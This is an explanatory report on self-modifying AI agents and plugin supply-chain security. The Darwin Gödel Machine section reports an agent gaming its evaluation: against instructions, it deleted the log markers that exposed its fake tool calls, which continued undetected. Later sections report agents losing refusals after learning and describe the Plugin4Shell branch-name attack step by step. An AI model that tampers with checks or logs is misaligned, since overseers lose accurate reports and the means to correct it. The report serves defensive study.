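Other researchers have built agents whose main purpose is to rewrite themselves. The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. For most changes, such a proof is impossible to find in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested the changes instead.

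Their system started with one simple programming agent, which could run commands and edit files. It then repeated the following cycle 80 times:

1. The system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examined the logs of its own test results and proposed an improvement.
3. It wrote the improvement into a copy of its own code, creating a new agent.
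4. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks, using more tasks for the more promising ones.
5. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

The underlying language model stayed the same throughout. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

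Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering. The agents began replacing a particular passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The gains came entirely from changes to the harness. Those models are old now, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

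Every edit in this system produced a new version, which ran in a sandbox while its parent stayed unchanged in the archive, so no agent was hot-reloaded. An agent can therefore improve itself without editing the copy people are using.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the model. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote imaginary tool calls and their results as plain text, including reports of tests that had never run. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 and hid the checking code from the agents.

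One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the checking code could no longer detect the imaginary tool calls, which continued.

A reviewer could easily have approved the edit, because a comment in the new code described it as using a structured format instead of text markers, which sounds like routine cleanup. It is unclear from the published account whether the model intended to defeat the check, but the effect on the score was the same either way.

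The researchers saw this kind of gaming less often when they hid the checking code, but the check still relied on a log that the agent could edit.

### What has changed since 2025

Newer systems let agents rewrite more of the improvement process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for choosing which agents to modify was fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable too, and its performance improved across several fields. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, had also made its modification procedure editable.

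Some systems have moved closer to hot reloading. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while solving a software problem. The survey also reports that Gödel Agent works by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. The version of such an agent that finishes a task may therefore differ from the one a tester examined before the task began.

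*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey, warns that a benchmark can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for selecting updates may have changed too. Suppose an agent may keep only edits that pass a safety test, but may also edit the test. A complete history could then list a hundred approved edits, even though the last fifty were approved under a weaker test.

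### Safety lost as agents learn

An agent can also become less safe when nobody is attacking it and it is only trying to work better. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents before and after changes to memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows to handle a task).

To test changes to memory, researchers had a programming agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. To test changes to workflow, they used an automated optimiser to rearrange another agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its programming. They then asked both agents to write harmful code.

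| What changed | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests carried out, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% and 54.4% | 0.6% and 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% and 5.6% | 54.4% and 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at each task and then combined them or picked the best. When the request was harmful, this last step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

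Agents also learned bad shortcuts from memory. The researchers gave seven models records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each action had received. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the previously rewarded action in more than 60% of the test cases, even though it was wrong for the new case. They never did this without the records. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety collapsed by round 60, and a test at round 50 would have given the operator no warning.

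Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task where a flaw in the tool could matter. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The team also hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time.

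Simple warnings helped only partly. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Asking agents to assess a project's safety before using it raised one model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%.

A longer prompt might weaken a model's safeguards whatever it contains, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, and the researchers then gave them harmful ones. For the control, they removed the learned experience and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that succeeded on BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser.

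| Model | Before learning | With learned experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone therefore explains little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think it happens because experience from successful tasks records how to get things done but rarely when to decline. Adding experience of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also made agents refuse more harmless ones. In a related set of agent variants, the researchers found that harm rates rose after learning in all seven models on all three tests, although some increases were only two or three percentage points.

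*MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that removing a memory that already contained the results of bad learning made attacks succeed much less often. An operator may therefore be able to undo some of the damage by deleting what the agent has learned, provided it is stored separately and someone notices the problem.

### Which risks need an attacker?

Many of these failures begin without an attacker, but some cause harm only when someone exploits them. For example, a weaker tendency to refuse does no damage until someone makes a harmful request.

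| Risk | Does it need an attacker to begin? | Does it need an attacker to cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves an injected instruction | Yes | No further action, once the instruction is saved |
| The agent adopts a tool with hidden malicious code | Yes | Sometimes, if the code waits for a trigger |
| The agent writes a tool with a security flaw | No | Usually |
| The agent refuses fewer harmful requests after learning | No | Usually, though an innocent user can also make a dangerous request |
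| The agent learns a bad shortcut, such as granting unjustified refunds | No | No |
| The agent removes evidence that a test relies on | No | No |

Filtering hostile text out of web pages would help only with the first row. For the last two rows, an operator has to examine what the agent has learned or changed, even if every user is honest.

### How Hermes writes and repairs its own skills

Hermes makes self-modification available to ordinary users. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes is instructed in its system prompt to save a skill when it has worked out a useful procedure, found a way past an error or been corrected by the user. It can also patch or delete existing skills. A background review looks for lessons after the agent responds, so a skill can change without a user request.

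By default, the agent makes these changes without approval. Owners can turn on a setting that holds each edit until a person has compared the old and new text and accepted it. Hermes also has a scanner that looks for dangerous patterns in skills the agent writes, but Nous Research leaves it off by default because it too often flagged legitimate work, such as tasks involving the user's SSH folder. The company is stricter about skills that come with a software project. Once the owner has trusted the project, Hermes scans each skill, rescans it whenever its contents change, and does not load any that the scan rates as dangerous.

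The background review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including ones that the user wrote or installed from a marketplace. Nous Research's *Curator* explains that Hermes then treats an installed skill as locally modified, and ordinary updates no longer overwrite it. This protects what the agent has learned, but if the publisher later fixes a security flaw, the owner won't get the fix without forcing the update. "Pinning" a skill in Hermes protects it from deletion but doesn't prevent these edits.

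Hermes is better at undoing changes than at preventing them. It records each edit to a skill in a ledger, with digests of the files before and after and whether the user, the agent or the background process made the change. The owner can reverse a single edit. But Nous Research calls the ledger "telemetry, never a gate", so an edit goes ahead even if Hermes fails to record it. The ledger is also stored in the skills folder, and the terminal tool runs under the same user account, so an agent that went wrong could presumably alter the record of what it had done.

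Mao and colleagues tested a stricter approach, SafeEvolve, on OpenClaw. When the agent writes a skill, a second model looks for unsafe passages, and another component can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. When a later task needs a skill, the system favours useful ones with a low risk score, and it retires those associated with harmful outcomes. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Some repaired skills became less useful because they had lost steps that later tasks needed. A gentler version kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's and still cut harm by 16 points. Part of the method depends on knowing that a task ended badly, which is easier in an experiment with automatic judges than on a user's own computer.

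### What to keep outside the agent's reach

The case for letting agents edit some of their own logic is strong. People often leave instructions out of date, and agents in Xu and Wu's experiment followed such instructions faithfully anyway. An agent that corrects a broken step saves the next user from the same failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains, and most combinations in Mao and colleagues' study also got better at harmless work. Requiring a person to approve every small correction would remove much of that benefit.

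The case for letting an agent change its own permissions, tests and logs is much weaker. An operator needs these to limit a bad edit, detect it and reconstruct it afterwards. If the agent can change them, the same mistake that makes it unsafe can also hide the problem. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest exploring designs in which a part of the system that the agent can't modify evaluates the rest and can stop it.

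Keeping these parts fixed doesn't seem to limit improvement much. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents without giving them control of its sandbox or selection process. Zhang and colleagues think the fixed selection process may eventually limit the system's progress, and the reported success of Hyperagents gives that view some support. But an agent could change how it searches for improvements while a test it can't edit still determines which ones are kept.

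A protected test still catches only the problems it measures. The workflow optimiser in Shao and colleagues' study had no need to tamper with anything, because it was looking for better programming results and nobody had asked it to preserve refusals. An operator who lets an agent improve itself therefore needs to test safety as well as usefulness after each change, even one that looks unrelated to safety.

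The protection also has to cover every way an agent can change a protected file. A rule that stops the agent's file editor from changing a log does little if its terminal can change the same log, so operators often use read-only files or a separate user account. They also have to protect the information a check relies on, such as the log in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

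## Do signatures and pins stop tampering?

Signatures and pins let an operator confirm that a file is exactly the one somebody reviewed, no matter how many servers have held a copy since. Making a skill's files read-only can keep an agent from rewriting them, but it doesn't establish that they were the approved files when they arrived. Forging a modern signature is impractical. Tampering instead succeeds because the agent software skips a check or runs it at the wrong time, or because the harmful part was never in the signed file.

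### Checking one skill from publication to use

Suppose a company publishes a skill for handling refunds. Its folder holds written instructions, a script and the definition of a refund tool. A full check has five steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file, lists the digests in a file called a manifest, and computes a digest of the manifest. That last digest identifies the whole folder.
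2. The publisher signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only somebody with the private key can make it.
3. The publisher uploads the folder and the signature to a marketplace. A reviewer at the operator reads this version, approves it and records its digest as a pin, somewhere the publisher can't write.
4. When someone installs the skill, the agent software recomputes the digest from the files it received. It compares the result with the pin and checks the signature against the expected publisher's public key.
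5. Each time the agent loads the skill, the software repeats the comparison on the text it is about to use, and refuses anything that doesn't match.

Let H be the digest function, m the folder that the reviewer read, and m′ the folder now at hand. The publisher computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)). The agent software should accept m′ only if both of these hold:

- Verify(public key, H(m′), s) is true, so the publisher vouched for this folder
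- H(m′) equals the pin, H(m), so the reviewer approved this exact version

If the publisher signs an update that nobody at the operator has read, the update will pass the signature check but won't match the pin.

Changing one letter of a text produces a digest that bears no resemblance to the old one. Suppose the developer has left "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as a placeholder description for the refund tool. Under SHA-256, a widely used digest algorithm, the digest of that sentence begins d7a8fbb3. If somebody changes "dog" to "cog", it begins e4c4d8f3. An operator can't tell from the digests how much has changed, and so needs a copy of the old text to see whether a mismatch is a corrected typo or an attack.

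Digests can also change when a tool definition's meaning hasn't. MCP tool definitions are sent as JSON, a text format in which spacing and field order affect the digest but not the meaning. The publisher and client have to convert the definition to the same standard layout before computing the digest. Otherwise the check raises false alarms, and people learn to dismiss them.

### Why a check at installation doesn't cover a reload

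Installation checks cover only the copy that arrived. Employees, other programs and often the agent itself can edit the files on disk afterwards. When Claude Code's watcher detects a changed skill, the new text takes effect without an installation, so the installer's check never runs. The publisher's signature may still be in the folder, even though it no longer matches the edited file. A prompt stored in a database, like the one someone edited at xAI, may never have gone through an installer.

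The load-time check in step 5 closes this gap if the software computes the digest from the same bytes it gives the model. A program that checks a file and then reopens it by name reintroduces the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw on a smaller scale.

Checking digests takes very little time, since an ordinary laptop can hash hundreds of megabytes a second and most skills are a few kilobytes of text. The main drawback is that every legitimate edit needs a new approval before the agent will use it, which removes much of the convenience of hot reloading. The list of approved digests and the program that checks them must also be protected from anyone who can edit the skill, including the agent, because someone who can change both the file and its recorded digest can make them match again.

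### Sigstore, SLSA and model signing

Signing schemes have often failed because publishers lose their keys, leave them on old laptops or copy them into build scripts. Sigstore, an open-source project launched in 2021, avoids long-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for ten minutes. The developer's software signs the artefact, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. Anyone who later verifies the artefact checks that the signature was logged within those ten minutes.

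The log is append-only, so other people can detect it if anyone removes or rewrites an entry. Publishers who monitor the log can discover signatures that somebody else made in their name, but the log doesn't prevent malicious signatures.

A valid Sigstore signature proves little by itself, because anyone with a suitable account can make one. Karli could have signed the altered Paperclip skills as Karli, and the signature would have been valid. The verifier therefore has to specify which account should have signed.

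SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines build provenance, an attestation of which source code went into a package and which service built it. At build level 1, the provenance only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the project's own build steps. A verifier can use provenance to catch a package whose code did not come from its public repository. But this check won't catch a malicious line that a developer commits to that repository, because the record of where the package came from will still be accurate.

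Provenance also adds less for a text-only skill, since there is hardly anything to build. Who changed the source and who reviewed the change matter more. SLSA has since added a separate track for source code, whose highest level requires review by two people.

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also hosts Sigstore and SLSA, released a scheme for signing AI models. It works much like the steps above, with a signed manifest that covers every file in a model's folder. It was designed to protect weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, but would work equally well for a folder of skills. It can't help an operator who calls a model on the provider's servers, because the operator never receives the files.

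By late 2026, agent products had adopted pins more than signatures. The main coding agents could pin a plugin to an exact commit, a saved state of a Git repository. GitHub listed this option as new in a test release of Copilot's command-line agent from around July. The MCP extension for skills supplies digests. Signing was mostly optional or absent. Anthropic's packaging tool for MCP bundles, which are archives containing a server to run locally, has been able to sign and verify bundles since 2025, but publishers can leave them unsigned. Many other MCP servers reach users through npm and PyPI, where publishers can choose to provide provenance signed with Sigstore. In March, Cano Gabarda found no widely known initiative for signing skills. There seems to be no public count of plugins whose signatures are checked by an agent before loading.

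Administrators gained more control over where changes come from. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, GitHub added a setting in November that makes Copilot's skills, hooks, MCP servers and extensions arrive only through plugins, so administrators have only one kind of package to review and pin. Some runtime logic still falls outside plugins. For example, the Copilot release that introduced commit pins also made long-running sessions refresh their organisation's managed settings every hour.

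### The ETDI proposal for signed tool definitions

MCP tool definitions have no field for a signature. *ETDI* (2025) proposed adding one. The provider signs a single definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The client must verify the signature before using the tool, and must reject the definition if the check fails or if it doesn't trust the signer. Published versions can't be changed, so any change requires a new version, and the client then asks the user to approve the tool again.

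Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day tool switched to a hostile description after the user had approved it. ETDI's signatures would not have stopped that attack, because the attacker was the publisher and could have signed the new description too. The protection would have come from the new version number and the renewed request for consent. The signatures help mainly against other attackers, such as someone who alters a definition on its way to the client or an impostor who copies a well-known tool's name.

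Renewed consent works only if people read what they approve, and Kraishan's study of the MCP registry suggests that clients would have to ask for it often. Even careful reading may not be enough, as the revised ticket tool in the Beijing train case showed.

Under *ETDI*, a change in the server's code should also lead to a new version and a new approval, which would make the change visible. This works only if the publisher issues a new version whenever the code changes, because the client can't inspect the server's code.

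The paper supports its scheme with reasoning about the design and diagrams of attacks. It does not measure how often the scheme stops attacks on working agents or how users respond to repeated requests. Neither MCP nor any widely used client has adopted the scheme, as far as is publicly known. Clients that keep their own digests of approved definitions can get much of the benefit without waiting for MCP to adopt it.

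### How Plugin4Shell got round the pins

In September 2026, AIR, the security company behind the landing-page experiment, published details of a design error in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pins. *Plugin4Shell* reports that all four agents requested the pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it.

A plugin marketplace lists where to fetch each plugin, often a Git repository. To prevent rug pulls, it can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the commit's contents and history, and which therefore works as a digest. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation describes a pinned installation as immune to branch moves and to force-pushes, which overwrite a branch's history.

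But Git also lets people give branches almost any name, and a branch is only a movable label for a commit. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot used this:

1. A marketplace reviewed a plugin and pinned the commit.
2. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository created a branch whose name was the same 40 characters, put different code on it, and made it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent copied the repository and ran `git checkout` with the pinned hash.
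4. Git found both a branch and a commit that fitted the request, and chose the branch.
5. The agent installed the attacker's code and reported a successful installation at the pinned commit.

The attacker has to make the branch the default, presumably because a fresh copy of a repository normally has a local branch only for the default. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's name for whatever it fetched last. If the default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead of the fetched commit.

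Plugin4Shell worked because the agents used a Git hash as a name to look something up and never compared it with the result. Approving a specific hash protects against tampering only if the agent makes that comparison. Git's 40-character hashes use SHA-1, an old algorithm for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017, but Plugin4Shell didn't need that weakness.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that identifies the commit actually in place after the checkout and aborts if it differs from the pin.

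### How many people were exposed?

To exploit the flaw, an attacker must control the repository of a plugin that the victim has installed or is installing. The attacker might be the plugin's author or might have stolen the maintainer's account. This requirement qualifies AIR Security's description of the flaw as zero-click and its estimate that millions of agents are vulnerable. According to Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the attack needs no click when automatic plugin updates are on. The user must still have chosen to install the plugin earlier.

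AIR Security acknowledges that a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins stored on GitHub were therefore not open to that form. The figure of millions presumably counts users of the four products, and far fewer of them must have had a pinned plugin from another host. Restricting a marketplace to GitHub would not have protected Gemini CLI users, because `FETCH_HEAD` doesn't look like a hash.

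AIR says that its own marketplace and plugin filter were not affected, so the disclosure also advertised its products. There is still good evidence for the flaw, because OpenAI's public changelog for Codex includes an entry titled "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", which is the step that was missing.

### Which agents have been fixed?

The table combines AIR Security's dates, as Digital Matters reports them, with what others could find in public.

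| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | AIR found the flaw |
| June | AIR reported it to all four developers |
| 16 June | Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.179, and confirmed to AIR the next day that this version contained the fix |
| 4 August | Google confirmed to AIR that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not patch it |
| 12 August | AIR verified the fix in Codex, which is in version 0.146.0 |
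| 17 September | AIR published the flaw, with no fix reported for Copilot |
| 27 September | Digital Matters found no Copilot changelog entry about checking the commit |

Claude Code and Codex users are therefore protected if they run those versions or later. Google had moved ordinary Gemini CLI users to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Anyone who still uses Gemini CLI with plugins remains permanently exposed to the flaw.

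As of early December, there is no public evidence that GitHub has fixed the flaw in Copilot. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects GitHub's announcements, and its entries for the last week of November list many repairs to plugins, permissions and the sandbox but no check of pinned commits. That doesn't prove the flaw remains, because Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179, which cover connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading speed, don't mention the fix either. An operator can check a plugin by running `git rev-parse HEAD` in its folder and comparing the output with the pin, if the agent has kept the Git data there.

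Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw, and The Hacker News had reported on 18 September that none of the four developers had published an advisory. Many companies decide what to update by checking their software against lists of CVE numbers. That check would not have flagged an old copy of Claude Code for this flaw.

### A signature proves origin, not good intent

When every check works, the operator knows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be harmful. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the harmless versions and the malicious one with the same key. A signature would not have helped users then, but a pin to an earlier version would have, since users who stayed on one never got the harmful line.

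Pins block good updates as well as bad ones, so a pinned plugin with a security flaw stays flawed until someone reviews the fix and moves the pin. Checking signatures doesn't keep out flawed versions either, because an old version's signature stays valid after the publisher releases a fix. An attacker who controls a download server can offer the old, vulnerable version, and a client that checks only the signature will accept it. The Update Framework, a design that several package systems use, counters this with signed lists of current versions, each of which expires after a set time.

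Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends treating coding agents as untrusted code, because they run with the developer's privileges and take in material from strangers. This caution is reasonable even for a plugin with a valid signature, because only permissions and sandboxing, not the signature, limit what the plugin can do once it runs.

### Stolen keys and build accounts

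An intruder who takes over the account that publishes releases can ship malware with a genuine signature. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds signed and distributed the result as an ordinary update.

Pillar Security reports that in 2026 an attacker obtained a powerful access token for Trivy, a popular open-source security scanner. The attacker pushed changes past the project's branch protection, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious editor extension under the project's name. The extension tried to use AI coding agents on the victim's computer to collect sensitive information and send it out. All of this took less than 45 minutes, and most teams would need longer than that to notice and revoke a credential.

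The deleted releases included their checksums, which are digests that users can compare with a download. Anyone who relied on the project's page for these digests could no longer verify a download, but an operator who had stored them separately could still have recognised a good copy. This is one reason to record a pin during review instead of fetching the expected digest along with the file.

Publishers can make signing keys harder to steal. As of version 0.147.0, OpenAI no longer exports the private signing keys it uses to prepare Codex for Macs, and relies on a key vault instead. A vault lets a build system use a key without holding a copy, so an intruder can't take the key and sign malware with it later. But while the intruder controls the build system, the vault may sign whatever they submit. Sigstore leaves no lasting key to steal, but someone who takes over the developer's account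 can also get malware signed, by requesting a new key.

### Links, servers and combinations

A signature covers only the bytes that went into the digest. AIR's landing-page skill would have passed every check described here, both when it was published and when the attack happened, because the harmful instructions were on a web page. Skill developers can reduce the problem by copying outside documentation into the package, where the manifest covers it, but they then have to update the copy themselves, and many skills are designed to work with live information.

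Signatures and pins also can't verify the code running on a remote MCP server. Evidence about that code would have to come from the server's hardware, through attestation of the whole machine.

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) examines how parts that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one skill helps with debugging by gathering an application's settings files, including passwords, into a folder called `diagnostics`, and another sends that folder's contents to a software supplier's support desk. A reviewer could reasonably approve either skill, and both publishers may be honest, but an agent that has both may send the passwords to the supplier. An attacker could also write both skills without including a line in either file that a scanner would flag.

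Reviewers can't inspect every combination by hand, since just twenty skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The agent software adds more interactions. Until a fix on 26 November 2026, approving an MCP server's tools in Copilot could also approve Copilot's built-in requests, such as shell commands, if the server's name matched a built-in permission type. Releasebot lists the fix among dozens of routine ones. The bug could affect a server with a harmless definition, harmless code and a valid signature.

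Operators can pin the whole combination by computing one digest over the full list of skills, plugins, tool definitions and settings. Adding a twenty-first skill then changes the digest, even though the other twenty are unchanged, and the agent won't start with the new set until somebody approves it. This ensures that somebody has had the chance to test the set in use, though it doesn't reveal whether the set is dangerous. Permissions that never let an agent both read passwords and send data outside would prevent the harm in the example, even if nobody had foreseen it.

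The table compares the three checks. The signature and pin columns assume that the agent software verifies signatures and pins properly at installation, and the last column assumes a comparison with the digest the reviewer recorded.

| Attack route | Publisher's signature | Pin to a reviewed version | Check at each load |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces a package in the marketplace | Stops it, if the agent requires the real publisher's signature | Stops it | Stops it |
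| The publisher releases a malicious update | No protection | Stops it until someone moves the pin | Stops it until someone approves the update |
| An intruder signs malware with a stolen key or build account | No protection | Stops it until someone moves the pin | Stops it until someone approves the update |
| The package is malicious from the start and the reviewer misses it | Helps only if the operator rejects unknown publishers | No protection | No protection |
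| A server offers an old version with a known flaw | No protection | Stops it, unless the pin is to that version | Stops it, unless that version is still approved |
| The repository's owner substitutes a branch for the pinned commit, as in Plugin4Shell | No protection if the owner also signs | Stops it only if the agent confirms which commit it received | Stops it |
| An insider, an intruder or the agent edits the installed files | No protection | No protection | Stops it, unless the editor can also change the approved digest |
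| A linked web page changes | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| A remote server changes a tool's definition | No protection if the publisher signs the change | No protection after installation | Stops it, if the client checks every definition it fetches |
| A remote server changes its code behind the same definition | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Harmless components become harmful together | No protection | No protection if each has its own pin | Forces a new approval if one digest covers the whole set |

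## What does a frozen deployment protect, and what still changes?

A check at each load can catch an altered skill. With a frozen deployment, the operator tries to prevent alterations by keeping the runtime logic the same until the next release. This blocks live edits by staff, intruders and the agent itself. But the agent still has to read new emails, documents and tool results, and some of these can influence it as strongly as its own instructions.

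### The layers of a frozen agent

Freezing an agent takes several measures, because each part of the runtime logic can change in its own way.

| Layer | What the operator does | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Starts only the image with the approved digest | Someone puts a different image behind a tag such as "latest" |
| File system | Makes the agent's own files read-only | A hijacked agent saves an injected instruction in a skill |
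| Dependencies | Lists the exact version and digest of every library, and blocks other installations | A library's publisher releases a malicious update |
| Prompts and skills | Builds them into the image | An employee edits the live prompt, as happened at xAI |
| Tool definitions | Keeps the approved copies and refuses any that differ | A server swaps in a hostile description, as in Invariant Labs' test |
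| Model | Requests a dated version | An untested model replaces the tested one, usually through a routine upgrade |
| File watching | Turns it off | A saved edit loosens the approval rules within seconds |
| Credentials | Gives the agent none that can alter its deployment | A hijacked agent releases its own altered version |

The layers depend on one another. Read-only files give little protection if the agent holds a credential that can deploy a new image. If the files are writable, turning off file watching only keeps an edit from taking effect until the next restart.

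Locking dependencies doesn't by itself prevent an agent from installing something new during a task. Pillar Security's *Dynamic/On-the-Fly Dependency Injection* gives the example of an agent that installs a Python package containing a backdoor. It recommends disabling such installations or allowing only approved packages. A customer-service agent can easily work without installing packages, but a programming agent often can't, so its operator might allow installations only in a separate sandbox that holds no valuable credentials.

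Most agents also need somewhere to write temporary files, and the agent software must not load instructions from there. In Claude Code, for example, an agent may be able to give itself a new skill by writing one to the subfolder where it is working, even if the main skills folder is read-only. Owners can also split OpenClaw's configuration across several files, so protecting only the main one would leave the others open to edits.

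### What to freeze in a refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through a separate service. The service allows at most $100 per refund and 50 refunds an hour, and it pays only to the card used for the order.

| Part of the agent | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and refund procedure | Frozen | They tell the agent when to pay |
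| Refund tool's definition and the agent's permissions | Frozen | They determine what the agent can do |
| Limits in the refund service | Frozen, outside the agent | They must hold even if the agent misbehaves |
| Customers' emails | Changing data | Reading them is the agent's job |
| Orders and delivery records | Changing data | They have to be current |
| The agent's memory of past cases | Hard to classify | A remembered fact can become a rule |
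| Help pages that the agent searches | Hard to classify | They contain facts and policy |
| Customers' saved preferences | Hard to classify | A preference can turn into an instruction |

An agent's memory that a customer's last parcel arrived broken is data. If the agent remembers that customers with broken parcels don't need to send photographs, it has changed the refund procedure, even though the frozen skill still requires them. The operator could limit memory to facts about individual customers, in fields such as "last refund date", and require a new release for any general lesson. The agent would learn more slowly, but one odd case couldn't change how it treats other customers.

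Help pages cause a similar problem because staff outside the engineering team often edit them. If the agent searches these pages for the returns policy, whoever edits the policy page can change the agent's decisions. The shop could build the policy into the image and let the agent search live pages only for facts such as opening hours. Changing a single number can also change the policy. Raising the return period from 30 days to 3,000 would make almost every past order refundable, so the frozen code should accept only values within a reasonable range.

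Saved preferences are safest when customers choose from fixed options, such as email or text message. A free-text box would let a customer save "never ask me for proof of purchase", and the agent would read that sentence in every later conversation.

The decision to freeze a piece of text should therefore depend on how changing it could alter what the agent does, more than on its file format. No such sorting is complete, because a language model may follow an instruction wherever it appears, so the limits in the refund service still matter when text left unfrozen contains a harmful instruction.

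### How Apple and Google restrict code fetched after review

App stores and browser makers have dealt with the same problem for years. After a reviewer approves an app or extension, its developer could change what it does by sending new code from a server.

Rule 2.5.2 in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbids apps from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. Some educational apps may download code if users can view and edit all of it. A stricter rule for the Mac App Store also covers "resources" that add functions or "significantly change the app from what we see during the review process". An agent skill downloaded after review would probably count as such a resource, even if it contained only text.

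Google has a comparable rule for Chrome extensions. Before the current extension format, Manifest V3, developers could load scripts from any web address, according to Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations*. Now they have to put all the code in the package that Google reviews. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* lets extensions fetch outside data, but that data "must not contain any logic". Google exempts two documented programming interfaces and code that runs isolated from the extension's powers.

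Google also forbids developers to build an interpreter that runs complex commands from a remote source, "even if those commands are fetched as data". Otherwise, a developer could submit a harmless interpreter and later send it a harmful program. A language model that reads instructions from a web page works like such an interpreter. AIR's landing-page skill relied on this, since the reviewed file sent the agent to a page that AIR could rewrite. A skill marketplace could adopt Google's rule and reject skills that take their procedures from outside pages. It would lose some useful skills, and its reviewers would have to decide whether each linked page contains facts or instructions.

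Nobody seems to have publicly measured how many harmful changes either company's rule has prevented. The rules also leave a gap, because a developer can hide a feature in the reviewed package and switch it on later. Google lets extensions fetch settings that determine which features are enabled, as long as the package contains all the logic. Apple has long banned hidden features, but Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, reports that the company restated the ban in October 2026 as rule 2.5.19. Apple mentioned apps that waited until after approval to reveal "nudification" features, which create fake nude images of real people.

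*Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of AI "nudify" apps in the App Store in January 2026. Some of them may have offered the feature openly from the start, so the finding is better evidence about Apple's enforcement in general than about its rule on downloaded code. The hidden features show why an agent's remote settings need review too. An operator that can switch a frozen agent between "strict" and "lenient" refunds has to test both settings.

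### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute proves what it runs

Customers usually have to take an operator's word that its deployment is frozen. Attestation can give them evidence. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Apple records measurements of each software release, which work like digests, in a public log that nobody can alter without detection.
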